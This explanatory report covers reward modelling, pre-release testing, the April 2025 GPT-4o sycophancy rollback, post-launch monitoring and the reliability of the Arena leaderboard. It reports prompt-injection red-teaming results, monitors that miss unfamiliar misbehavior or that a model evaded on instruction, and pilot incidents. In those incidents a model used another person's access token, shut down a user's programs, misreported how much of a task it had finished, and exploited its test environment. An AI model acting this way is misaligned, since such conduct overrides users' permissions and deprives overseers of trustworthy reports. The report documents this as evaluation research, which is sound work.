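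Meta took several precautions against errors in its reward models. It scored versions of the model with another reward model trained on more varied data, and had GPT-4 compare their replies with ChatGPT's. Each new batch of training comparisons also included replies from both the new version and the previous one, so the raters producing the training data were also checking whether the model had become worse.

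GPT-4 rated Llama 2 more favorably than human raters did. It preferred the latest version to ChatGPT more than 60% of the time, while human raters gave that version 36% wins and 31.5% ties, or about 52% if a tie counts as half a win. The two tests used different prompts, so the gap isn't an exact measure of GPT-4's error, but Meta would have overestimated its model if it had relied on GPT-4 alone.

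A model's average performance can also improve while it gets worse at a particular task. The third version of Llama 2 was better overall, but Meta noticed through qualitative analysis that it had become worse at writing rhyming poems. Meta had trained that version only on replies from the version before it. For later versions, it added the best replies from all earlier versions, which fixed the problem.

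### Rewards from models and automatic checks

Developers don't need human raters where a program can check the answer. For Llama 3, Meta generated about a million coding conversations and kept only those whose code passed automatic analysis and tests. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first, and the model corrected them after seeing the error messages. The model had also written the tests and could change them, so a pass didn't guarantee correct code. People also contributed little in some other areas, writing only 2.4% of the multilingual examples Llama 3 learned from.

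Another model can rate open-ended replies in place of people. In *Tulu 3* (2024), from the Allen Institute for AI, GPT-4o rated four replies to each prompt from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness, and the ratings determined which replies counted as preferred. More recent methods often use rubrics. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a model reads a reference answer and writes a weighted rubric, marking each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. For the supplier's email, stating the new date would be essential and offering an unauthorised discount would be a pitfall. The judge model in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, or calls a scoring program if a program can score it.

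xAI extended the approach to qualities that seem to depend most on human taste. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company used advanced reasoning models as reward models to improve style and personality as well as helpfulness. The announcement doesn't name these models or give their criteria, and it doesn't explain how xAI checked their taste against people's. xAI did compare the result with its previous model in a blind trial on live traffic before the full release.

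A model that judges well in a test may still work poorly as a source of reward in training. The 2026 survey of reward hacking describes reward models that reason before scoring. These models beat simpler ones on validation tests, but their advantage shrank, and often reversed, when researchers used them to train language models. Similarly, *Optimizing the Score* reports that a revised prompt raised the match between a model's explanations and the expected ones from 23% to 80%, but the model had copied the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

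Rubrics can be gamed in the same way, since a reply can repeat the right keywords without being any better. *AMARIS* (2026) uses another model to look for keyword stuffing, flattery and padding in the replies and to revise the rubric. This may catch familiar tricks, but the model could miss others.

People still write prompts and example answers, decide what a rubric should reward, and supply comparisons that show whether a judge model's preferences resemble people's. Users also contribute. For example, OpenAI added their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward for its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing the final system against human judgments that were not used in training, however the reward was produced.

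Leading companies disclose little about how they divide this work between people and models. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which scores Anthropic's disclosures about Claude 4, a 2025 model, confirms that paid workers choose between replies, evaluate safety and try to make the models misbehave. Anthropic also trains on data generated by models, but it doesn't reveal what it uses that data for. It doesn't publish its current instructions to raters, their pay or how much data they produce.

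## How do developers test a finished model before and during its release?

After training a model, the developer has to decide whether to release it. In its May 2025 post-mortem, OpenAI said it checked new versions of ChatGPT with automated test sets, spot checks by staff, safety tests, and finally a small A/B test, in which some users get the new model while others keep the old one and the company compares their reactions. Each check can find faults that the others miss, but someone still has to decide what to do when the results conflict. When they conflicted in April 2025, OpenAI made a choice that it later called wrong.

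### Automated test sets and spot checks

OpenAI's automated test sets cover maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Because the tasks stay the same, engineers can run them on every version and see at once whether a skill such as coding has become worse. The company treats the scores as a stand-in for how useful the model will be, but the tests can only reveal faults that someone thought to look for.

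An update also combines many small changes that engineers first tested separately. Changes that look good one at a time can do harm together, so developers also need to test the combined model.

The staff who do the spot checks judge the model partly against the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The weakness of these checks is coverage. If a fault affects a share $q$ of conversations, the chance of meeting it at least once in $n$ conversations is

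$$1 - (1 - q)^n$$

If staff hold 200 conversations with a model, they have an 87% chance of seeing a fault that affects one conversation in 100, but only an 18% chance of seeing one that affects one in 1,000. Spot checks like this therefore work best for faults that appear in almost every reply, such as an irritating tone.

Experts can also check replies on a subject they know well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's pre-release tests, describes such a check. In tests on suicide and self-harm risk, 99.75% of the model's replies to single messages counted as harmless, and 82% of its replies in longer conversations were appropriate. Anthropic's specialists then read replies and found problems that the scores didn't fully reflect. The model tended to suggest substitutes for self-harm that are clinically controversial and lack evidence of benefit, and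 it gave wrong information about whether helplines keep calls confidential.

The specialists also read replies about eating disorders, in which the model often referred people to the National Eating Disorders Association helpline, which has been out of service since 2023. A test for harmful content could easily miss this error if the reply was otherwise kind and careful. Anthropic changed the system prompt on its own site to recommend other organisations and advised developers who build products on the model to do the same.

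In another test of Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked crowdworkers to chat with its models and try to get them to make false statements. Raters compared each reply with one from the previous model, Opus 4.5, and chose the more honest of the two. Opus 4.6 had the highest win rate when it could reason at length before answering, although Anthropic warns that an unusually large allowance for reasoning may have affected the comparison. People can press a model on an evasive answer, which isn't possible with a fixed list of questions. But raters who don't check the facts may mistake a frank manner for honesty.

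### Safety tests and red teaming

Some safety tests are "blocking", meaning a bad result can stop the launch. In May 2025, OpenAI's blocking tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. The company also tested replies to questions about suicide and health, and checked whether its most capable models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. It also had tests for made-up facts and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch.

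In red teaming, people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Human red teamers can change their approach after a refusal, and they sometimes discover things they weren't looking for. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes what happened when OpenAI gave outside red teamers early access to a more humanlike voice mode in 2024. They thanked the chatbot more often and, when the testing ended, told it "I'll miss you". The voice mode led OpenAI to run its first study of how the chatbot affected users' emotional well-being.

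A model can do well in red teaming mostly because the attackers were weak. This happened when Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack a model. The model operated a computer through its screen while a program from the security company Gray Swan attacked it. The program, which draws partly on human attackers' insights, never succeeded when the model reasoned before acting. Gray Swan then supplied a stronger attacker. Given 200 attempts at each goal, and with Anthropic's extra safeguards switched off, it achieved 78.6% of its goals against both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

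Developers can reuse attacks that people have already invented. Gray Swan runs an online arena where thousands of expert red teamers develop attacks, and it turns those that work on several models into a fixed test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test using 1,810 attacks from another Gray Swan arena. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks had an estimated success rate of 8.5% against Astra, compared with 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A fixed set makes such comparisons easy, but Anthropic warns that it can create false confidence, because a model that resists known attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones. OpenAI reruns attacks from earlier rounds and also uses both people and attacker models to look for new ones. In a system card from June 2026, Anthropic lists a live bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding attacks that work.

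Sometimes a model scores so high on automatic tests that they can no longer settle a safety question, and the developer has to rely on people's opinions. Anthropic could use test scores to rule out that a model was able to automate its research only if the scores fell below certain thresholds, which Opus 4.6 had roughly reached. The company therefore relied mainly on its staff's impressions of the model and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher with the tools available then or soon after, though some thought it could with sufficiently powerful tools. The survey was very small for such an important judgment, and everyone in it worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

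### Early access and pilot use

People who use a model for their own work give it messier tasks than a test designer would. Anthropic let its staff use several late versions of Opus 4.6 and asked them to report surprising behavior, which produced hundreds of observations. In one case, an employee asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but the model wasn't logged in. It searched an internal system, found an access token that it had identified as someone else's, and used it. Another time, it shut down everything the user was running on a machine in order to stop one program that seemed broken.

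These reports led Anthropic to build new automatic tests that measure how often the model acted without approval to finish a task. Anthropic also had an older Claude model check about 10% of Opus 4.6's actions while staff used it for ordinary coding work, and this turned up similar incidents but nothing more serious. A small group of outside customers, who were mainly testing the model's abilities, reported that it was sometimes more thorough than they wanted and occasionally switched languages unexpectedly.

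Employees aren't typical users, however. The machine-learning researcher Lambert (2025) points out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that many people at leading companies use carefully written prompts or special versions of a model, so they may not notice how it behaves with an ordinary user who wants advice about a personal problem.

Outside partners can partly fill this gap. OpenAI collected feedback on real uses from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT-5.5 (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, 2026). Anthropic also gave some customers early access to Claude Fable 5, and they ran their own tests. Partners can judge a model by the standards of their own business, using documents and software that the developer may never have seen. But the developer chooses them, so they are unlikely to represent everyone who will use the model. The public also sees only some of what they find.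 Anthropic published customers' comments on its launch page, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, where a company is unlikely to include harsh criticism.

Early access can also limit the damage a new model might do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published before GPT-6 Astra's release, described a plan to open the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a group of testers first.

### A/B tests and silent rollouts

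In an A/B test, the company normally chooses at random which users get the new model. If the groups are large, they will be similar on average, so a clear difference in their reactions probably comes from the model. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. The prompts come from real users, and each kind of request appears as often as it does in normal use, which is hard to achieve with a test set.

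Averages from an A/B test can hide serious harm to a small group. After the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With some 800 million users, that is about 560,000 people, but an A/B test with 10,000 users would include only about seven of them. Even if the new model harmed all seven, the average rating would barely change, and some of them might give the model a thumbs-up.

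A company can run such a test without telling users. From 1 to 14 November 2025, xAI used preliminary versions of Grok 4.1 for a growing share of the traffic on its website, its mobile apps and the social network X. In blind pairwise comparisons during the rollout, users preferred the new model to the old one 64.78% of the time. Users who don't know about a new model can't be influenced by publicity for it, and a gradual rollout limits how many people a serious fault can affect.

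The result is hard to interpret precisely. xAI doesn't say how many votes it collected or how it counted ties, and since it tested several preliminary versions, the figure may not describe the one it released. The votes also don't show whether the preferred replies helped people. In one of xAI's examples, a user writes about missing a cat so much that it hurts. The new model's reply is about twice as long as the old one's, much more emotional, and ends with a heart. Many people would probably choose it, but an immediate vote can't show whether it was more comforting an hour later.

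In late January 2026, Anthropic ran a week-long A/B test of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on its own service. Other Claude models then searched for seven kinds of problem in conversations that users had rated or safety filters had flagged. Users were less likely to talk Opus 4.6 than Opus 4.5 out of its principles over a long conversation, but Opus 4.6 more often misreported how much of a task it had finished.

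A second method gave different results. Anthropic took conversations with older models and had Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 each write a new reply at the point where things had gone wrong. This time Opus 4.6 misreported its work less often than Opus 4.5 and was no better at holding to its principles. Neither method is clearly right. In the A/B test, each model's earlier replies had shaped the conversation, while in the second test both models continued an older model's conversation. Anthropic also hadn't fully checked whether the automatic labels were accurate.

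### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of release testing involved OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback and memory and to include more recent data. It added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training reward.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions and kept a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. The company then ran A/B tests. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back every day.

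The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did its own "vibe check". A member told the reporters that HH had felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly.

OpenAI describes this warning more mildly, saying that some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off but were more concerned about tone and style. It says they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. But three employees told the Times that the team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. The difference matters because a vague feeling is easier for managers to overrule than a specific complaint.

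OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, even though its Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy and the company had discussed the risk for some time. Its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. Without one, OpenAI had to weigh good test scores and A/B results against the testers' impressions. It launched the model mainly because the users who had tried it liked it.

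Lambert finds the decision understandable. He estimates that a company checks hundreds of signals before a release, and researchers spend their careers improving scores. The new model did well on so many measures that it was easy to assume they covered everything important.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user jokingly proposed a café that served soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying reports. One user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

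By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The model OpenAI rolled back to, a version from late March called GG, still had the sycophancy problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the last couple of updates had both made the model too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

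If GG was already sycophantic before OpenAI added the new reward based on thumbs ratings, that reward can't fully explain HH's sycophancy. OpenAI said in its early assessment that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse. The Times reports a similar conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. OpenAI could have tested the reward's effect by training a version of HH without it, but its post-mortem gives no such result.

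### What users like and what serves them

Suppose the supplier from earlier in this report likes the warm email B, gives it a thumbs-up and sends it. A week later, the client claims the 10% discount that the supplier never meant to offer. The supplier is unhappy with the email but will probably not change the rating. Both an A/B test and a reward based on the ratings would count B as a success.

In ordinary use, the person who rates a reply also wrote the prompt. Lambert quotes John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, who suspects that sycophancy arises from this overlap. A separate rater might notice that a business plan is poor, but the user who wrote it has just been told by the model that it's brilliant.

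OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first statement after the rollback, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help in cases like the supplier's, where the user eventually discovers the mistake. It would help less if the user never found out, or kept coming back because of the flattery.

HH had done well on the share of users who returned each day, a measure that covers more than a single reply. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Times that return visits show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. That may often be true, but in a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who are already lonely or distressed may use a chatbot more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy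 use harmed them, but it suggests that a developer can't treat frequent use as proof of benefit.

Lambert raises the possibility that HH was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only in personal reflection and debate. If so, the A/B test may have measured average preference correctly and still been a poor basis for the decision, because slightly friendlier replies to thousands of coding questions don't make up for encouraging someone to stop taking their medication.

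Critics disagree about whether OpenAI wanted a model that would keep people talking. Lambert thinks it didn't, and calls the failure a training and evaluation error. He says he has spoken with the people in charge of training model behavior at leading companies, and that they aren't trying to increase user retention. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the share of users who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure for OpenAI. These accounts are compatible, since the people who train a model and the people who choose which version to launch may have different goals. A company that selects models partly by return visits could end up with a flattering one without intending to.

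Georgetown Law's brief puts more blame on the company's safety culture. It notes that OpenAI had lost many safety researchers over the previous year and had reportedly cut the time and resources for safety testing two weeks before the update. This is suggestive, but a larger team might not have caught the problem, because the tests that could block a release were mostly about malicious users. The lack of a sycophancy test and the decision to overrule the testers are more direct explanations, and OpenAI admits both.

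### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to improve its A/B tests. It said it would treat problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to stop a launch, even when the only evidence was people's impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to give spot checks more weight, to let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before release, and to explain known limitations even for small updates.

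At the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law complained that outsiders couldn't tell whether any of this had happened, because OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone independent to verify them. Eight days later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) provided some evidence. The company had scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of messages, the standard GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

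OpenAI was now measuring sycophancy in both its automatic tests and its A/B tests, so it had kept at least that promise. The improvement is large, but the figures come from OpenAI's own definition and scoring. Similar scores were also used as a reward, so the model may have learned partly to avoid whatever the scoring detects. A post in the series *GPT-5s Are Alive* argues that training against obvious flattery could eventually produce flattery that users don't notice, though it accepts that subtler flattery was a large improvement in the short term. Zvi, a blogger who writes about AI, judged in a later summary of the model's reception that GPT-5's sycophancy "still isn't great".

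Steven Adler, who used to lead OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities, wrote *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* soon after the rollback. He agreed that the company should have had a sycophancy test but asked what it would have shown. A bad score in April would have quantified the testers' unease. But without an agreed limit, managers could have set the score aside because of the good A/B results, just as they did with the testers' warning.

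OpenAI later extended its tests to related problems. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published in October 2025, describes work with more than 170 mental health experts and a new test set for emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI reported a 65–80% reduction in replies that fell short of its standards. Users can also now choose among several personalities for ChatGPT, another change OpenAI had promised.

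The evidence on the other promises is weaker. The nearly 200 partners who tried GPT-5.5 gave feedback before its release, but they weren't ordinary users who had volunteered for an alpha phase, and there seems to be no public record that OpenAI has run one. For GPT-6 Astra, the company introduced tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it as a coding agent, followed by a period of restricted use. These tests are for misaligned behavior, and the alignment tests in the system card mostly concern agents that evade restrictions or mislead users about their work. The promise that would have mattered most in April 2025 was to let testers stop the release of a popular model just because it felt too flattering, and OpenAI hasn't shown that they could do so now.

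Commercial pressure also returned quickly. Some users found GPT-5 cold and missed the old model. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told all employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to the Times. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Monitoring and feedback after launch

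Once a model is public, far more people use it than any test could include, but the developer still has to notice what goes wrong. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for psychological distress. Altman and other company leaders learned of the problem partly from emails sent in March by people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. The company has since begun to search for discussions of suicide and self-harm.

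Developers can also turn users' complaints into tests for the next model. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI took conversations in which users had reported a factual error and had the new model answer instead. Its individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims in each reply. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also checked whether the model repeated the exact error the user had reported. Conversations with reported errors are harder than average, so the results don't show how often a typical user encounters an error.

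OpenAI uses more typical conversations to predict how a new model will behave before anyone outside the company can use it. Software removes identifying details from recent conversations with the current model, the new model rewrites the last reply, and an automatic system labels the result. OpenAI used this method to estimate that about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies might break its harassment policy before any other safeguards were applied. A spot check would probably miss violations this rare. But OpenAI calls the method experimental and says its estimates are sometimes badly biased. The method also can't show how a user would respond to the new reply, so it may miss problems that build up over a long conversation.

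The same method works for coding agents, but because agents change files and run programs, OpenAI built a simulator that imitates the responses of outside tools and keeps the candidate away from live systems. When OpenAI showed another model a real record and a simulated one, it identified the real one only 52.5% of the time, which is close to guessing. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and got about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

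People review only a small part of what such systems flag. At the time of GPT-5.5, a monitoring model rated possible misbehavior by OpenAI's coding agents from 0 to 4, and people mainly read the cases rated 3 or 4. The monitor recognized serious examples of familiar kinds very well. To test it on unfamiliar kinds, researchers removed the description of one type of misbehavior at a time from its instructions. It still gave 95% of the serious cases at least a 2, but fewer than half got a 3, so people would probably not have seen most of them. OpenAI said it was working on ways to show reviewers unusual cases with low ratings.

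By September 2026 OpenAI was monitoring every use of GPT-6 Astra that involved tools, whether by customers or staff. Inside the company, the monitoring system alerted people who could stop the work. But when researchers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

Anthropic seems to have made a similar move towards monitoring. The section on pilot use in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, covers monitoring inside the company and one incident reported by an outside tester, in which the model exploited a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it. The monitoring found the model working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs checked. The Opus 4.6 card, published seven months earlier, had also included reports from staff and customers. The newer card's list of honesty tests no longer includes the crowdworker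 comparison either. Anthropic still employs crowdworkers, and it may have continued to collect the reports and run the comparison without publishing the results.

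## How do public voting sites rank models, and how far can the rankings be trusted?

A developer's A/B test compares only its own models. To see how a model does against its competitors, developers and journalists often look at Arena, a website where the public compares models from many companies. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It became a company in 2025, was known for a while as LMArena, and was renamed Arena in January 2026.

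### From votes to scores

On Arena, a visitor types a prompt and gets replies from two unnamed models. The visitor can vote for one, call a tie, or reject both. According to its *FAQ*, the site reveals the models' names straight after the vote, and votes cast while the names are visible don't count towards the ranking. Visitors can vote as often as they like, and Arena doesn't pay them.

A plain win rate would be unfair here, because a model that happened to meet weak opponents would look too good. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every model a score $s$ such that

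$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(s_A - s_B)/400}}$$

Reward models use the same formula on a different scale, and Arena fits its scores to votes in the same way. A model with a 30-point lead should win about 54% of votes, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%. The scores also predict results for pairs of models that voters never compared. If A is 30 points above B and B is 30 above C, A should beat C about 59% of the time.

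Until December 2023, Chatbot Arena used Elo ratings, which come from chess and change after every game. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, reported in *Chatbot Arena* (2023) that the Bradley-Terry scores replacing them were much more stable.

The ranking model assumes that each competitor has a single, fixed strength. A language model that writes excellent code but poor poems has no single strength, so its score is an average that depends on what visitors ask. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated four models with different strengths on two kinds of task. When the mix of tasks changed halfway through and one model had already been retired, the final ranking was wrong. The mix of prompts on Arena does change, with those in languages other than English rising from 23.9% of the total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

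The top models' scores now differ very little. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese news site, gives the text ranking for the first week of September 2026. Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 points (±5), Claude Opus 4.6 had 1505 (±4), and all of the top ten had at least 1492. A model with a 15-point lead should win about 52% of votes against the lower-ranked model, and an evaluator would need about 4,200 direct comparisons to detect that lead with 80% power. Even Qwen3.8 Max, in 22nd place, should win 46% of its direct comparisons with the leader.

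Since November 2025, Arena has shown the best and worst rank that each model could plausibly have. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire margin of error lies above its own. Fable 5's score had a margin of 1502 to 1512, and Opus 4.6's had one of 1501 to 1509. These margins overlap, so either model could have been first. They account only for chance in which votes came in, not for voters with unusual tastes or developers who choose what to submit.

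### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters tend to favor long, neatly formatted replies. In August 2024 the group running the site introduced "style control", which estimates how much of a model's success comes from this. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which adds differences in style to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\log \frac{P}{1-P} = (\beta_A - \beta_B) + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

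Here $P$ is the chance that A wins, and $\beta$ is a model's strength, which Arena converts into its score. The four $z$ terms measure differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. The length term starts from

$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

which LMSYS then rescales so that the effects of the different features are comparable. For the supplier's warm email, three times as long as the plain one, the fraction is 0.5. For replies of 520 and 500 words it is only 0.02.

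Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists and less for headings and bold text. If the coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, a reply one standard deviation longer than an equally good one would win about 56% of votes against it. That advantage equals 43 rating points, nearly three times the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026. Adjusting scores for these features moved GPT-4o mini from sixth place down to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th up to 10th.

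The adjustment can remove too much, since a step-by-step explanation may be both longer and better. LMSYS acknowledged that its method can't separate voters' preference for length from their preference for content. The adjustment can also remove too little. The original version didn't account for warmth, flattery or a confident tone, which voters may reward just as much.

### How developers use the site

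Developers can test a model on Arena under a code name before releasing it. OpenAI tested GPT-5 as "summit", according to SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation startup LMArena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026). Arena privately gives the developer the model's score and its conversations, with personal details removed. The developer can't get this information from its own tests, because it can't normally put an unreleased model in front of the public next to a competitor's.

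Since September 2025, Arena has also sold AI Evaluations, a service that gives developers and other businesses detailed results from its voters. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users, over 82 million votes to date and annualized revenue of $100 million. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar* (2026) notes that customers pay for what they use, so the income may not recur.

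Some of the companies on the leaderboard are therefore paying the company that runs it. There seems to be no public evidence that Arena has moved a customer up the ranking, and doing so would endanger the reputation that makes its data worth buying. Outsiders can also check part of the work by running *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's code for calculating the rankings, on the votes the company has published.

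Voting sites publish only a fraction of their votes, and outsiders can't check decisions such as which models to show more often or how many private tests to allow. A conflict of interest is more likely to affect these decisions than the scores. For example, a strict limit on private tests would annoy the developers that spend most on evaluation.

### Llama 4

In April 2025 an "experimental" version of Meta's new model, Llama 4 Maverick, took second place on the leaderboard. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and the public couldn't download it. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when the site added it, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

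Style control accounted for only a little of this. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests but struggle* reported that the experimental version fell from second to fifth when style control was applied. The two versions may also have differed in substance, but most of the experimental version's appeal probably came from qualities that can't be measured by counting words, lists and headings.

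Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules didn't expressly forbid customised versions. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), the site's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to suit human preferences. They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and promised to change the rules.

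Under the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants a leaderboard score before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. This addresses the mismatch in the Llama 4 case, but a developer can still tune the model it releases to please Arena's voters.

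### Why publishing the best of many variants inflates a score

Singh and colleagues found that Meta tested 27 unnamed variants on Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4. They attributed 10 more variants to Google and found none from academic laboratories. The team collected about 5,800 contests between January and March 2025 and identified the unnamed models by asking them who had made them, a method that can produce mistakes. The team was led by researchers at Cohere, whose models also compete on Arena. A developer could test many variants, release the one with the best score, and leave the other results unpublished.

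Suppose Meta had submitted 27 identical copies of a model whose true score was 1400. If a copy gets $n$ votes in fairly even contests, the standard error of its score is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ points, or 11 points for 1,000 votes. Some copies would score above 1400 and others below it, purely by luck. On average, the highest of 27 such scores is two standard errors too high, so the best copy would get about 1422. The gain depends on the number of copies and the number of votes each one receives:

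| Identical copies tested | Average gain with 1,000 votes each | Average gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the gain at about 11 points for 50 tests with 3,000 votes, close to the figure in the table. The company adds, correctly, that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. If the lucky copy with 1,000 votes then gets 2,000 new ones, its 22 extra points shrink to about seven. Arena now labels the score of any model it tested anonymously as preliminary until the model has "enough" votes from after its release, although the rules no longer give the figure of 2,000 that the company proposed in 2025.

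Singh and colleagues suggested a much larger effect. The text of their paper reports a simulated gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, but a summary box gives about 100 points from 10. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the company's technical reply, objects that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants' scores would differ. It adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between variants, and that one purpose of a benchmark is to help developers find their best model.

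The distinction is sound, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Suppose the true scores of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 1,000 votes. The winner's measured score will be about 46 points above the average variant's, a gain that a competitor testing only one variant doesn't get. About 11 of those points are luck, which new votes will gradually remove. The other 35 will stay, because they reflect a real advantage in winning votes on Arena. Whether that advantage makes it a better model depends on whether Arena's voters reward the right things, and Llama 4 is a reason to doubt that they do.

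Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1069 and 1052, with four models in between. Two different late versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the identical copies were within each other's margins of error, but a developer that published only the higher score would still have gained four places.

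Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every variant's score and limit each developer to a small number of private variants, perhaps three at a time. Arena has done neither, and says that every developer may test as many variants as its system can handle and that it helped Cohere test nine models in early 2025. Willison objected that Arena's first response to the paper ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and pick the best. Letting every developer test freely also gives the most help to companies that can afford to build many variants.

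### Unequal access to data

A developer whose models appear often also sees more of what voters ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of Arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. On some days, a single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of contests, while the highest rate for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%.

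LMArena replied that open models took part in 40.9% of contests and accused the researchers of leaving many of them out. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, since adding the 8.9% that went to fully open-source models to the 29.7% brings the researchers' total to 38.6%, nearly the same as LMArena's. The company also said it showed the best models more often because visitors wanted to use them. It corrects for this when it calculates scores, so appearing more often doesn't directly raise a model's score.

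Developers could raise a model's ranking indirectly by training on Arena data. Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples. Their win rates against a fixed opponent on 500 prompts from the site were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% respectively. Scores on a general knowledge test didn't improve. LMArena objected that a language model had judged these contests, so they don't show how much the training would help with human voters. The objection is fair, but training on the site's own prompts would probably still help a model there somewhat.

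The company also argued that about 70% of prompts each month are new, so it is impossible to prepare for them. But the other 30% aren't new, and a new prompt can still resemble an old one. In the researchers' sample, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

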